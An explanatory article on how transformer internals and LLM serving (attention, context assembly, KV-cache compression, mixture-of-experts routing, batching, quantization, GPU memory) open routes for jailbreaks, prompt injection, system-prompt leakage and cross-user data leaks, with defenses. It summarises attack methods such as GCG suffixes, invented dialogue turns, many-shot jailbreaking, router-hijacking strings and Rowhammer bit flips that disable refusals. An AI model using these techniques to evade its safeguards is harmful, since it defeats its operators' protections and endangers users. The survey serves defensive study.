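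One experiment used 300 pairs of attacks, each with one failed and one successful attack on the same request. Copying only the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

To measure how much the suffix contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output $y$ at the last template token into the parts $y_j$ that come from each earlier token $j$. Each part is the token's value vector, scaled by its attention weight and summed over the heads. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is then

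$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in T} y_j\right) \cdot y}{\|y\|^2}$$

The scores of all tokens add up to 1. In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, such as random words, formatting requests and handwritten jailbreaks. The forbidden request contributed almost nothing. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest.

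The researchers then tried to suppress the effect while the model was running. They took the largest 1% of attention weights from the user's text to the template tokens and reduced the corresponding contributions to a tenth. This method doesn't require knowing which words form the suffix. They designed the test set so that 60% of its attacks were successful, so only the drop from 60% is meaningful. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers with those of an older model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

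| Model | Attack success: before / after | AlpacaEval win rate: before / after | MMLU accuracy: before / after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% / 9.3% | 65.6% / 63.4% | 56.7% / 55.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.0% / 16.3% | 35.2% / 34.2% | 57.5% / 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% / 23.7% | 54.3% / 52.7% | 67.3% / 66.7% |

That is a small drawback for such a large reduction. But these suffixes were all optimized against models without the suppression, and an attacker who optimized against a model with it might find better ones. The discovery also helps attackers. When the researchers made the search also optimize for attention to the template tokens, the average suffix for Gemma worked on 21% of requests instead of 11%. They tested only GCG and models with up to 8 billion weights, so the results may not apply to jailbreaks written in ordinary language or to the largest commercial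 models.

### Do attention weights explain behavior?

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights show what a model relied on, a dispute Dangal and Shakya summarize. Jain and Wallace found that changing the attention weights in text classifiers often had little effect on the answer, and concluded that the weights weren't faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this doesn't rule out every explanatory role for the weights.

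A head multiplies each attention weight by the token's value vector, so a large weight adds almost nothing to the output if that vector is close to zero. Many models put a large share of attention on the first few tokens, called attention sinks, regardless of their content.

Dangal and Shakya added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which some researchers think help models keep track of context. The bonus raised the average weight on these tokens by 16% to 24%. It had no measurable effect on GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B, mixed effects on OPT-1.3B, and possibly harmful effects on Llama-3.2-3B. Inserting commas at clause boundaries, however, improved the models' predictions over distances of 40 to 80 tokens. An inserted comma has its own vector, which changes in every layer as it takes in information from the preceding words, and this may matter more than how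 much attention weight the comma gets.

The experiment covered distances below 100 tokens in small models without chat training, and the researchers confirmed the added attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. The experiment also raised attention weights equally in all heads. Chen and colleagues got a modest improvement by raising them only in selected heads, and Ben-Tov and colleagues stopped most attacks by blocking one path. So attention can cause a behavior, but a high average weight is poor evidence that attention caused it.

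Attention weights can still help detect an injection without identifying what causes the failure, as in the detector that Gupta and Tembey tested. An engineer who wants to repair a model needs evidence that the weights cause the failure, because changing a weight that only accompanies it won't prevent it.

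## Conversation history, truncation and compression

Attention covers only the tokens of the current request, and a model keeps nothing from one request to the next. If the manager asks a follow-up question about the stranger's email, the assistant's code has to send the email again, along with everything else the model needs. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes this as the default for its models. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, sends the system prompt, project background, every earlier message and tool result, and the new message with each request.

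An email assistant might build its context from five sources:

| Source | Who writes it | How long it stays in use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | the developer | every request |
| Earlier turns | the manager and the model | until the code drops or summarizes them |
| Tool results | whoever wrote the email or web page | until the code drops or summarizes them |
| Retrieved documents | anyone whose text is in the searched collection | whenever a search finds them |
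| Saved notes | the model, from anything it has read | until someone deletes them |

Anyone who controls one of these sources can influence the reply, and so can anyone who affects what the code leaves out. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) report that in November 2026 the company began testing message threads, which keep the conversation on its servers so that the caller sends only new messages. The server then does part of the assembly, but the model still has no memory of its own.

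### Edited and invented turns

If the assistant has refused to share a supplier's prices, an API caller can replace the refusal with a reply that lists the first two prices, then ask for the rest. The model receives the same tokens as if it had given that reply. Anthropic's guide states that callers may write earlier assistant messages, and developers have good reasons to do so, such as showing the model a sample reply.

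*Dialogue Injection Attack* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much invented turns help a jailbreak. After ten queries, its attacks succeeded on 89% of AdvBench requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 82% with GPT-4o. The better of its two methods got past five defenses 93% of the time on average. Both models date from 2024, and such figures go out of date quickly. In the same tests, two older single-message jailbreaks did 67% and 99% worse on Llama-3.1-8B than on Llama-2-7B.

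A chat user can't write the model's past replies unless the application carelessly tokenizes role markers in her message as real ones. Keeping the marker format secret is a poor substitute for correct tokenization, and switching a model to a different format can reduce its performance. When Meng and colleagues retrained Gemma-2-2B to use another model's template, its AlpacaEval score fell from 41.2 to 28.8.

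Invented turns can also work as examples. Models pick up patterns from examples in their context without any change to the weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A developer uses this when she includes three sample summaries in the prompt. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) used it to get around safety training, by filling the context with hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly. The effect followed a power law. If $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability of a harmful reply and $n$ the number of examples, then roughly

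$$L(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Suppose $C = 16$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. With 4 examples, $L$ is 8, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.03%, and with 256 examples, $L$ is 1, which corresponds to about 37%. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* shows nearly the same pattern for harmless tasks, so a developer can't simply train away in-context learning without losing something useful.

Schaeffer, one of the researchers, writes that a few examples usually don't work, and that fine-tuning against the attack only increased the number needed. If training doubled $C$ in the illustration, an attacker would need 1,024 examples instead of 256 to reach 37%. At 200 tokens per exchange, that is about 205,000 tokens, which fits easily into the million-token contexts of Anthropic's recent models. The original curve is also not an upper limit, because a later paper, *PANDAS*, made the attack much stronger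 by rewording the invented exchanges and choosing their topics to suit the request.

Old turns can mislead a model even if nobody has tampered with them. If a manager said last month that deliveries come on Thursdays and corrects this today, the model may still follow the older statement. *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025) attributes this partly to attention dilution and proposes subtracting a penalty from the attention scores of old turns, but not from those of the system prompt. With the paper's settings, the penalty lowers the score of a turn 16 turns back by 1, which multiplies its weight before normalization by 0.37. Only someone who controls the model can add the penalty, and it also applies to old warnings that the manager still wants the model to follow.

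### What truncation drops first

Every model has a maximum context length, and developers often set a lower limit to save money. Suppose the email assistant allows 7,000 input tokens, and its code keeps the latest messages that fit. The manager has already had two exchanges with the assistant when the stranger's email arrives. Counting backward from the end gives:

| Item | Tokens | Running total | Kept |
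| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stranger's email | 4,000 | 4,000 | yes |
| New request | 100 | 4,100 | yes |
| Second exchange | 1,500 | 5,600 | yes |
| First exchange | 1,100 | 6,700 | yes |
| System prompt | 400 | 7,100 | no |

If a conversation is 100 tokens too long and the code drops the oldest item first, it drops the system prompt. A stranger can cause this without knowing the limit by sending a very long email. Better training wouldn't help, because the model never receives the instructions.

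The developer can set aside 400 tokens for the system prompt before counting anything else. The code then drops the first exchange instead of the system prompt, and that exchange may have contained the manager's request to double-check anything from this sender. Limiting each email to 3,000 tokens would keep the whole conversation, but the assistant would miss the end of any longer email.

Some interfaces make the mistake less likely. Anthropic's interface has a separate field for the system prompt, so code that shortens the list of messages doesn't touch it. Developer instructions in the first user message can still be lost. A long input can also cut off the reply. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude 4.5 and later models accept a request even if the input and the maximum reply length together exceed the context window, and stop writing if the window fills up.

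### Injected text in summaries

Instead of dropping old messages, the code can have a model summarize them, which engineers call compaction. Suppose the stranger's email contains the sentence "Your office has agreed to Friday deliveries from now on." Before compaction, the sentence is in a tool message, inside an email with his name on it. Afterward, only "Deliveries have moved to Fridays" may remain, without its source and in the same style as the accurate parts of the summary.

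Compaction may also give text from the stranger's email more authority. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, recommends a simple form of compaction that puts the summary and the next instruction in a single user message. Anything that survives from the email therefore moves from a tool message to a user message, which models are trained to treat as more authoritative. The stranger needs no access beyond sending the email, though he can't be sure that his sentence will make it into the summary. A false fact or a standing instruction has a better chance than an obvious command, because a good summary is supposed to keep facts and standing instructions.

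The developer can tell the summarizing model to record who made each claim and to leave out instructions that came from outside text. She can also keep everything from outside sources in a tool message. This takes more tokens, and the first measure depends on a model that has just read the injection.

Since September 2026, Anthropic's server has been able to return a summary as a signed block, which the caller sends back in place of the old messages. The signature can show that the server produced the summary, but not that a stranger's claim repeated in it is true.

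### Retrieved documents and saved notes

Many assistants search a collection of documents for material relevant to the user's question. A common method turns the question and each document into vectors, $q$ and $d$, and picks the documents with the highest similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

If the collection includes the manager's old mail, a question about deliveries can retrieve the stranger's email months after she read it. He can make this more likely by writing about subjects she will probably ask about.

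An attacker's text can last longer in saved memory than in the conversation history. Some assistants write notes for later use, such as "The supplier delivers on Fridays", and load them at the start of every session. An injection then has to succeed only once, when the model decides what to save. *Hidden in Memory* found that how often this works depends heavily on the model.

An email that the assistant summarizes once gives the stranger one attempt to influence it, but a saved note gives him another attempt in every session that loads the note. These attempts aren't independent, because each session loads the same note, but one can still succeed after an earlier one fails.

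Notes can also move between sessions. Anthropic offers memory stores that agents can read and change, and since August 2026 customers have been able to attach them to agents running on their own machines. The software copies the store to the machine and sends the agent's changes back, so an injected note can reach any later session that uses the same store.

The manager could approve each note before the assistant saves it, but she would soon tire of this if there were many notes. Recording the source and date of every note is less work and makes a bad note easier to find and delete.

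A service can also limit what an agent does with text from a given source. Since October 2026, the tool that Anthropic's managed agents use to open web pages has accepted only addresses that have already appeared in certain places, such as a user's message or a search result. Attached documents and the output of ordinary tools don't count, so the tool normally wouldn't open a link in the stranger's email. But it would accept the link if the developer copied a summary containing it into a user message.

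### Anthropic's prefix check

Recent Claude models reason before they answer. The API returns this reasoning in encrypted blocks, and the caller sends them back with the rest of the conversation. Anthropic now checks whether the system prompt, the list of tools or any earlier message has changed since the model produced each block.

Suppose the assistant has read the stranger's email, reasoned about it and answered. If the developer's code then changes "Friday" to "Monday" in the stored email and sends the reasoning back, the API rejects the request by default. Reasoning from before the email remains valid. The code can add messages at the end or change settings such as the maximum reply length without causing an error.

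The developer guide explains that the check stops people from reusing reasoning under different, possibly hostile instructions. Anthropic's support article *Preserved thinking* explains more specifically that a caller could otherwise edit the conversation before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. Companies could then train their own models on the output without permission, which is known as distillation.

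Anthropic introduced the check with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, for accounts created since 31 August. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also apply it only to these accounts. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, apply it to every account.

Four of these models (Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2) also tie reasoning blocks to the account that created them and any accounts linked to it. If any other account sends such a block, the API drops it and answers without it. This helps protect private information in a leaked transcript and makes it harder for distillers to continue under a new account after a ban.

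The check protects the reasoning but doesn't authenticate the history. A caller who invents a conversation can write assistant messages without reasoning blocks, so there is nothing to check. A caller can also take a real conversation, remove all the reasoning and edit the rest, because the API lets callers omit old reasoning outside tool use. One optional setting makes the API drop the affected blocks automatically and answer the edited conversation.

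The check also doesn't detect an injection that was there from the start, so the stranger's email passes as long as nobody changes it. If the developer later finds the injected sentence and deletes it, the reasoning that came after it fails the check. She should probably discard that reasoning anyway, since the model produced it after reading the injection.

Honest developers now get errors too if their code drops or summarizes old messages but keeps recent reasoning, because the model produced that reasoning while the old messages were still there. Anthropic describes this as the second most common kind of edit. Developers can remove the reasoning as well, but the model may then write many more tokens to make up for it. They can also let Anthropic's server shorten the conversation, which doesn't count as an edit.

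### Discarding parts of the cache

A server can also shorten the history after the model has processed it, by discarding some tokens' entries from the key-value cache to save memory. Those tokens still appear in the prompt and in any log of it, but the model can no longer attend to them. Some of their information may survive in the cache entries of later tokens, which attended to them during prompt processing.

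Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested what this does to a system prompt with two parts. One part told the model not to reveal its instructions, and the other gave it a task, such as answering in a certain format. The researchers compressed the cache of the system prompt alone, on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They then either gave the model an ordinary request or asked it to repeat its instructions. The compression ratio is the share of cache entries the server discards:

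$$r = \frac{\text{discarded entries}}{\text{all entries}}$$

Leakage was measured as roughly how much of the hidden task text appeared in the reply, in the original order. With little compression, the models followed the task and did not reveal it. As compression increased, they mostly continued to follow the task but began to reveal it. Leakage was highest at intermediate ratios, where compression had largely removed the rule against revealing the text but left enough of the text for the model to repeat. With very heavy compression, leakage fell again because too much of the text was also lost.

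The secrecy rule suffered more because of which tokens the servers' software discards. StreamingLLM, one of the five methods tested, keeps the first four tokens and the most recent ones. If the secrecy rule has 100 tokens, the task that follows has 300, and there is room for 200, StreamingLLM keeps 4 tokens of the rule and 196 of the task. SnapKV keeps the tokens that the last few tokens attend to most, which also favors the later instruction.

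Putting the secrecy rule last protected it better, but the models followed the task less well. Removing equal shares of the rule and the task instructions isn't enough either. K-Norm, which discards keys with large values, came close to doing this but chose the wrong tokens, so the models leaked more and followed the task less well.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One protects chosen words of the secrecy rule from removal. The other, fair eviction, keeps the same share of every instruction. If $n_X$ and $n_Y$ are the lengths of the two parts and $b_X$ and $b_Y$ the numbers of tokens kept, then

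$$\frac{b_X}{n_X} = \frac{b_Y}{n_Y}$$

In the example, that leaves 50 tokens of the rule and 150 of the task. The table gives the average of the gain in task accuracy and the reduction in leakage, both on a scale from 0 to 1, for compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7.

| Method | Llama3: protected words / fair eviction | Qwen2.5: protected words / fair eviction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 / 0.220 | 0.169 / 0.183 |
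| SnapKV | 0.051 / 0.047 | 0.124 / 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 / 0.025 | 0.070 / 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 / 0.006 | 0.114 / 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 / 0.024 | 0.082 / 0.014 |

The paper describes the improvement as consistent, but the evidence is convincing mainly for StreamingLLM and SnapKV. Several of the smaller gains are no larger than their margins of variation. Both remedies slowed cache compression slightly, by milliseconds in the one method timed, and barely affected decoding speed.

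Any user can ask a model to repeat its instructions, but only the server's operator controls cache compression. A developer who rents the model may not know that the provider compresses the cache. The instructions can also leak without compression. In a further test with system prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models revealed much of the text even with the full cache.

Both remedies require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends. That is easy for a fixed system prompt, the only case tested, but much harder for a conversation that grows while the server compresses it.

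## Feed-forward layers, shared batches and stored weights

After attention has brought "Thursday" and "Friday" to the position where the summary begins, the feed-forward layer works on that position alone. In its simplest form it computes

$$\mathrm{FeedForward}(x) = W_2\,\varphi(W_1 x)$$

Training has fixed the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. The function $\varphi$ is nonlinear, and a simple version replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose $W_1$ has only three rows, rather than the thousands in a real layer, and turns $x$ into 2, −1 and 0.5. Then $\varphi$ changes these to 2, 0 and 0.5, so the layer adds twice the first column of $W_2$ and half the third column to the residual stream.

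The stranger's words help determine $x$, but they don't change the matrices. Anyone who can change the matrices affects every request the model handles.

### Experts and the router

Many recent models replace the single feed-forward network in a layer with a number of smaller ones, called experts, and run only a few of them for each token. Engineers call this a mixture of experts. A small extra matrix, the router, scores the experts. Xu and Belguith (2026), in *RouteHijack*, give the usual formulas:

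$$g = \mathrm{softmax}(W_g x), \qquad \mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in T} w_i\, e_i(x)$$

Here $g$ contains one probability per expert, $T$ is the set of the $K$ experts with the highest probabilities, and $e_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The weight $w_i$ is either the expert's probability or that probability rescaled so that the chosen experts' weights sum to 1. If four experts have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10 and $K$ is 2, the first two run with rescaled weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the other two don't run.

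Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, and each layer runs 8 of them per token. The model uses about 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights for any one token, but the server has to keep all of them in memory. Some designs, such as DeepSeek-MoE, add shared experts that run for every token.

The router chooses experts using the token's current vector, which already contains information from earlier tokens. "Friday" in the stranger's email may therefore go to different experts than "Friday" in the manager's request. If the second- and third-ranked experts have nearly equal scores, even a tiny change in the vector can swap one for the other.

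### Influencing the router with text

The 2025 studies SAFEx and SteerMoE found that refusals depend heavily on a small subset of experts. SAFEx switches those experts off, and SteerMoE changes the router's scores. Both methods require control of the forward pass, the computation from tokens to logits. An intruder on the host has that control, as does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, but a user of a hosted assistant does not.

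Xu and Belguith tested whether text alone can have a similar effect. Using an open model's weights, they compared which experts were active when the model processed a refusal and when it processed a harmful answer to the same request. They then searched for a short string that shifts the router away from the refusal experts when a user adds it to a forbidden request. As with GCG, an attacker needs the weights only to find the string.

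The table shows how often seven models gave a harmful answer to 313 forbidden requests. Xu and Belguith reran SAFEx themselves for comparison.

| Model | Experts per layer / run per token | No attack | Experts switched off (SAFEx) | Added text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 / 8 | 0.0% | 28.4% | 70.6% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 16 / 2 | 3.2% | 26.8% | 34.7% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 / 2 | 14.6% | 48.8% | 75.1% |
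| Qwen1.5-MoE | 60 / 4 | 4.2% | 35.0% | 87.2% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 64 / 6 | 19.8% | 35.6% | 89.1% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 64 / 8 | 2.6% | 28.4% | 72.2% |
| Pangu-Pro-MoE-72B | 64 / 8 | 5.2% | 30.0% | 55.9% |

Xu and Belguith explain that the added text worked better than direct control because switching experts off often damaged the models so much that they produced gibberish, which doesn't count as a harmful answer. The added text lowered scores on five ordinary language tests by an average of only 1.3 points.

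The "small subset" that the search targeted was the top 20% of all experts, ranked by how strongly they were linked to refusal. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that is more than 1,200 of the 6,144 experts across its layers. When the search targeted only the top 10%, average success over the seven models fell from 69.3% to 17.0%.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from routing. In addition to suppressing the refusal experts, the search penalized typical refusal words at the start of the reply. Without that penalty, average success was 29.1%. With only the penalty, it was 7.1%, the same as with no attack, and most models wrote largely incoherent text. So routing matters, at least for this method. Hunyuan-A13B fits this explanation less well, because its router gave the refusal experts slightly more probability just before the reply began, and the attack still succeeded 72.2% of the time. All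 seven models used these experts less while writing the harmful replies, but that is weak evidence, because the researchers had picked them for being less active in such replies.

An attacker who can't get the weights of a hosted model can search for attack strings on a related model whose weights are published. Strings found on one model raised the average success rate on five related models from 27.7% to 61.2%, although one of the five already answered 88.9% of the requests without an attack. The rise from 0.6% to 27.8% on the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B is more telling. A developer who builds an assistant on a fine-tuned open model should expect this kind of transfer. Xu and Belguith didn't test closed commercial models, or instructions hidden in material such as the stranger's email.

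They propose two defenses but tested neither. Developers could train models so that refusals depend on more experts, and providers could watch the router's probabilities for unusual shifts before the reply begins.

### Why identical requests can get different answers

A server has to reload the weights for every decoding step, so it processes many requests together in a batch and uses each reload for all of them. The manager's summary may share a step with ten other customers' requests or with none, and the size of the batch can change the summary slightly, even though none of the other customers' text enters her context.

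The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. The result depends on which two numbers it adds first:

$$(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 \;\to\; 100 + 0.4 \;\to\; 100$$

$$100 + (0.4 + 0.4) \;\to\; 100 + 0.8 \;\to\; 101$$

Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model adds long lists of numbers in every layer. On a graphics processor (GPU), programs called kernels split each sum into parts that run in parallel. The split depends on the batch size, so a busy server can add the numbers for the same request in a different order.

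At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest logit, which removes the randomness of sampling. But if "The" and "A" have almost the same logit, a rounding difference can change which is higher. The summary then starts with a different word, and every later token depends on that word.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again with batching, and generated 512 tokens for each. The first few hundred tokens were typically identical, and some replies matched completely. After the first difference, most replies diverged almost immediately.

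With ordinary kernels, a co-tenant has very little influence here. He can change the batch size by sending more or longer requests, but the numbers in his requests don't enter the manager's sums. He can cause a rounding difference this way, though he can't choose its effect.

### Batches and refusals

A rounding difference could still turn a refusal into an answer. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this by giving models the same prompts under different batch conditions, always at temperature zero. The prompts included both harmful requests and ordinary knowledge questions, to show whether refusals change more than other answers do.

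One part of the study varied which other requests were in a batch of eight. It found no overall effect, with enough data to detect a change of 4.7 percentage points. A test like this could easily miss an effect if other customers' requests changed only 1 outcome in 100. The outcome flipped in 31 cases, 28 of them from a safe reply to an unsafe one.

That lean is hard to interpret. Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which makes a real effect harder to detect. A larger comparison of 15 models, which varied the batch size, found the opposite lean, with 159 answers becoming refusals and 81 refusals becoming answers. The direction seems to depend on the model.

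Flips were rare. In a first experiment with three small models, automatic scoring flagged 63 prompts for review. Kadadekar found that only 17 were real flips and that most of the others were refusals in different words. That implies a rate of about 0.16%, or one prompt in 600, though it rests on one person's judgment. In the 15-model comparison, the uncorrected rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%. The method used for a model's safety training didn't predict its rate, which instead correlated at 0.91 with how often its outputs changed at all.

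A user who wants forbidden output has much better options than waiting for a batch that happens to produce it, so the result matters more to people who test models. A refusal rate measured one request at a time may not hold exactly on a busy server, so Kadadekar recommends testing with the batch size and kernels that the service uses. The tested models were small, mostly with 1 to 3 billion weights, and large models on many processors may behave differently.

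### The price of identical answers

Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Kadadekar reran 55 prompts whose scores had changed before. The scores of 22 changed again with vLLM's standard kernels, but none changed with its batch-invariant kernels, which also kept the text of all 55 replies the same.

These kernels are slower because they don't adjust their splits to suit each batch size. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests with standard kernels produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. If any caller can require determinism, one customer can slow down everyone in the batch.

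Gond and colleagues propose an alternative that generates tokens with the fast kernels, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. If a token differs, the server goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. The server can also skip the check for requests that don't need determinism.

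### Leaks through a shared scale

A co-tenant's own numbers matter much more if the server computes a shared quantity from the whole batch. Quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits, can create one. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, and the server has to decide how far apart to space them. In dynamic quantization, it works this out from the vectors $X$ it is currently processing:

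$$\alpha = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{255}$$

The server then rounds every number to the nearest multiple of $\alpha$. If $X$ contains the vectors of the whole batch, one customer's numbers determine how coarsely the server rounds another's. Suppose all the numbers in a batch lie between −1 and 1.55, so that $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the co-tenant's value of 0.537 becomes 0.54. If the manager's next token widens the range to −10 through 15.5, $\alpha$ becomes 0.1 and the same value is rounded to 0.5. The coarser rounding slightly changes the co-tenant's output in a way that depends on the manager's token.

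Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, showed that an attacker can recover the victim's text from this change. He compares the probability the server reports for his own top token with the values he gets when he runs the same model with candidate tokens in the victim's place. He tries likely words first, and each token he recovers makes the next easier to guess. He recovers the reply as the model writes it, so in the manager's case he would get the summary and not the email.

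In completed runs, Foerster and colleagues recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens in texts of up to 20 tokens. On text similar to the model's training data, 88% to 100% of runs finished within four hours, after an average of 424 to 1,343 guesses per token. On unfamiliar text, only 8% to 12% of runs finished within four hours.

These were ideal conditions. The largest of the three language models had 135 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in commercial models, and each batch contained only the attacker and the victim. On a larger server, an attacker could try to fill the rest of the batch with copies of his own request. He would also have to detect very small differences, since the test treated two values as equal only if they were within about a millionth of each other. When the researchers sent one prompt 20 times to a hosted Llama model at temperature zero, the reported probabilities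 varied noticeably, which could hide the leak.

The server can remove this leak completely by computing a separate scale for each token. That is usually more accurate and can be faster, so most language model servers already do it for 8-bit integers. But Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM's optional runtime quantization to 8-bit floating point used a shared scale by default, and that SGLang could be set to use one. Two general-purpose tools, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, also defaulted to shared scales. Scales that the operator fixes in advance also prevent the leak, because they don't depend on anyone's request.

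Earlier attacks exploited a different shared resource, the limited number of tokens in a batch that each expert can process in some mixture-of-experts systems. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona showed in 2024 that an attacker could fill an expert's quota with their own tokens and so degrade or steer another customer's output. In a second paper that year, Yona and colleagues recovered other users' prompts from a design in which experts choose tokens, by exploiting how the system broke ties. Neither attack works if every token gets its chosen experts regardless of what else is in the batch. In 2025, Küchler and colleagues showed that a model's architecture can also contain a deliberate leak between requests in the same batch, which someone who supplies the model's files could plant.

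### Behavior that appears after quantization

People who run models on their own machines usually quantize the weights too. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for a laptop.

Quantization rounds a model's weights, and the supplier of the file can exploit the resulting loss of information. If the quantized weights are multiples of 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many full-precision models turn into the same quantized one. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues showed that a supplier can craft a model that behaves normally at full precision but maliciously once a user downloads and quantizes it.

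Hashes, signatures and tests of the full-precision model don't help when the supplier is dishonest. The manager, or whoever set up her laptop, would have to test the quantized version that the assistant runs, and those tests would only find the kinds of misbehavior they were designed to detect.

Quantization can change a model's refusals even when the supplier is honest. Kadadekar reports that quantization had a much larger effect than batching in related experiments on the same setup, and recommends that operators check it first.

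### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can also change the weights after the server has loaded them. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the remaining digits. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, give the example of a weight of about −0.109:

| Bit flipped | Stored value | In decimal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ | −0.109 |
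| One of the digits | −1.875 × 2⁻⁴ | −0.117 |
| The highest exponent bit | −1.75 × 2¹² | −7,168 |

Flipping one bit can make a weight more than 60,000 times larger. Coalson and colleagues used a copy of each model to search for bit flips that stop it from refusing harmful requests but do little other damage. In ten open-weight models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, 5 to 25 flips made harmful requests succeed 80% to 98% of the time. In Llama-2-7B, 25 flips raised the success rate from 1.3% to 86.8% and lowered accuracy on ordinary tests from 52.2% to 50.3%.

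The attacker doesn't always need the exact model. Positions found on an earlier training stage of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, worked on 70.4% of requests to the finished version, but those found on a small Qwen2 model worked on only 16.4% of requests to a larger one.

Someone with full control of the host can simply overwrite the weights. Rowhammer is a way to flip bits without that control. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in rows. Reading some rows over and over can make the charge in a neighboring row leak until a bit changes, even if that row belongs to another program. (The same fault can alter text stored in the key-value cache.)

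Coalson and colleagues carried out the whole attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. They found ten bits they could flip, and the attack needed only two. The server kept moving the idle model out of GPU memory and back, so different weights could occupy the same two places in turn. After changes to 19 to 25 weights, five models with 7 to 13 billion weights complied with 69% to 91% of harmful requests. The changes last until the server reloads the model completely.

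The attack requires much more access than sending text to an API. The attacker must be able to run his own programs on the same GPU as the model, so the provider has to let customers take turns on that GPU. The provider must also use a particular memory manager, move idle models out of GPU memory, and leave the GPU's error correction off. In the demonstration, the attacker also knew the model's weights.

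Software defenses worked only against an attacker who didn't expect them. Resetting any weight outside its original range cut average attack success from 87.2% to 9.6%, but success rose to 70.2% when the attacker used only bit flips that kept weights within that range. Asking the model to consider the user's intention before answering reduced success to 7.8%, but an attacker who searched for flips with that prompt in place reached 88.7%.

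### Error correction and integrity checks

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores a few extra bits with the data, which the hardware uses to detect and repair errors. SecurityWeek reported that NVIDIA recommended ECC as a defense against Rowhammer in July 2025, after *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated eight bit flips on an A6000. ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory, according to *GPUBreach* (2026), and some owners leave it off for that reason.

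ECC no longer stops Rowhammer on every card. On the workstation cards described in *GPUThor* (2026), the code can repair one flipped bit in 16 bytes and detect two. With three or more, it may repair the data incorrectly and report no error. CyberInsider reports that the GPUThor researchers caused 387 double errors, which the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and two triple errors, which it repaired incorrectly. When the hardware detects an error it can't repair, the GPU stops all running programs and needs a reset. On an A6000 with ECC on, that happened about once every two hours.

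GPUThor mainly targeted the tables that control which memory a program may use. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes how an ordinary program on any of four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) could take over the host computer even with ECC on. The attacker is then a host intruder and no longer needs to flip individual weights. NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026, and the researchers set 15 November as the release date for their code.

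The risk depends heavily on the hardware. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that researchers tested these two other attacks on 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable, but couldn't compromise newer cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. *GPUHammer* reports no bit flips on an A100, a data-center GPU with a different type of memory, but its tests covered only one. An operator can turn on the IOMMU, which restricts the parts of the computer's main memory a GPU can reach. This blocks the route from the GPU to the host that GeForge and GDDRHammer use, but it doesn't protect weights in the GPU's own memory.

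Hash checks on the weight file, like those for templates and tokenizers, don't detect a bit that flips after loading. To detect one, the server would have to hash the weights in memory at intervals, and it would keep using an altered model until the next check. Reloading the model from a verified file removes any flips but briefly interrupts service. An intruder on the host could disable the periodic check, but a co-tenant who has flipped only a few weights couldn't.

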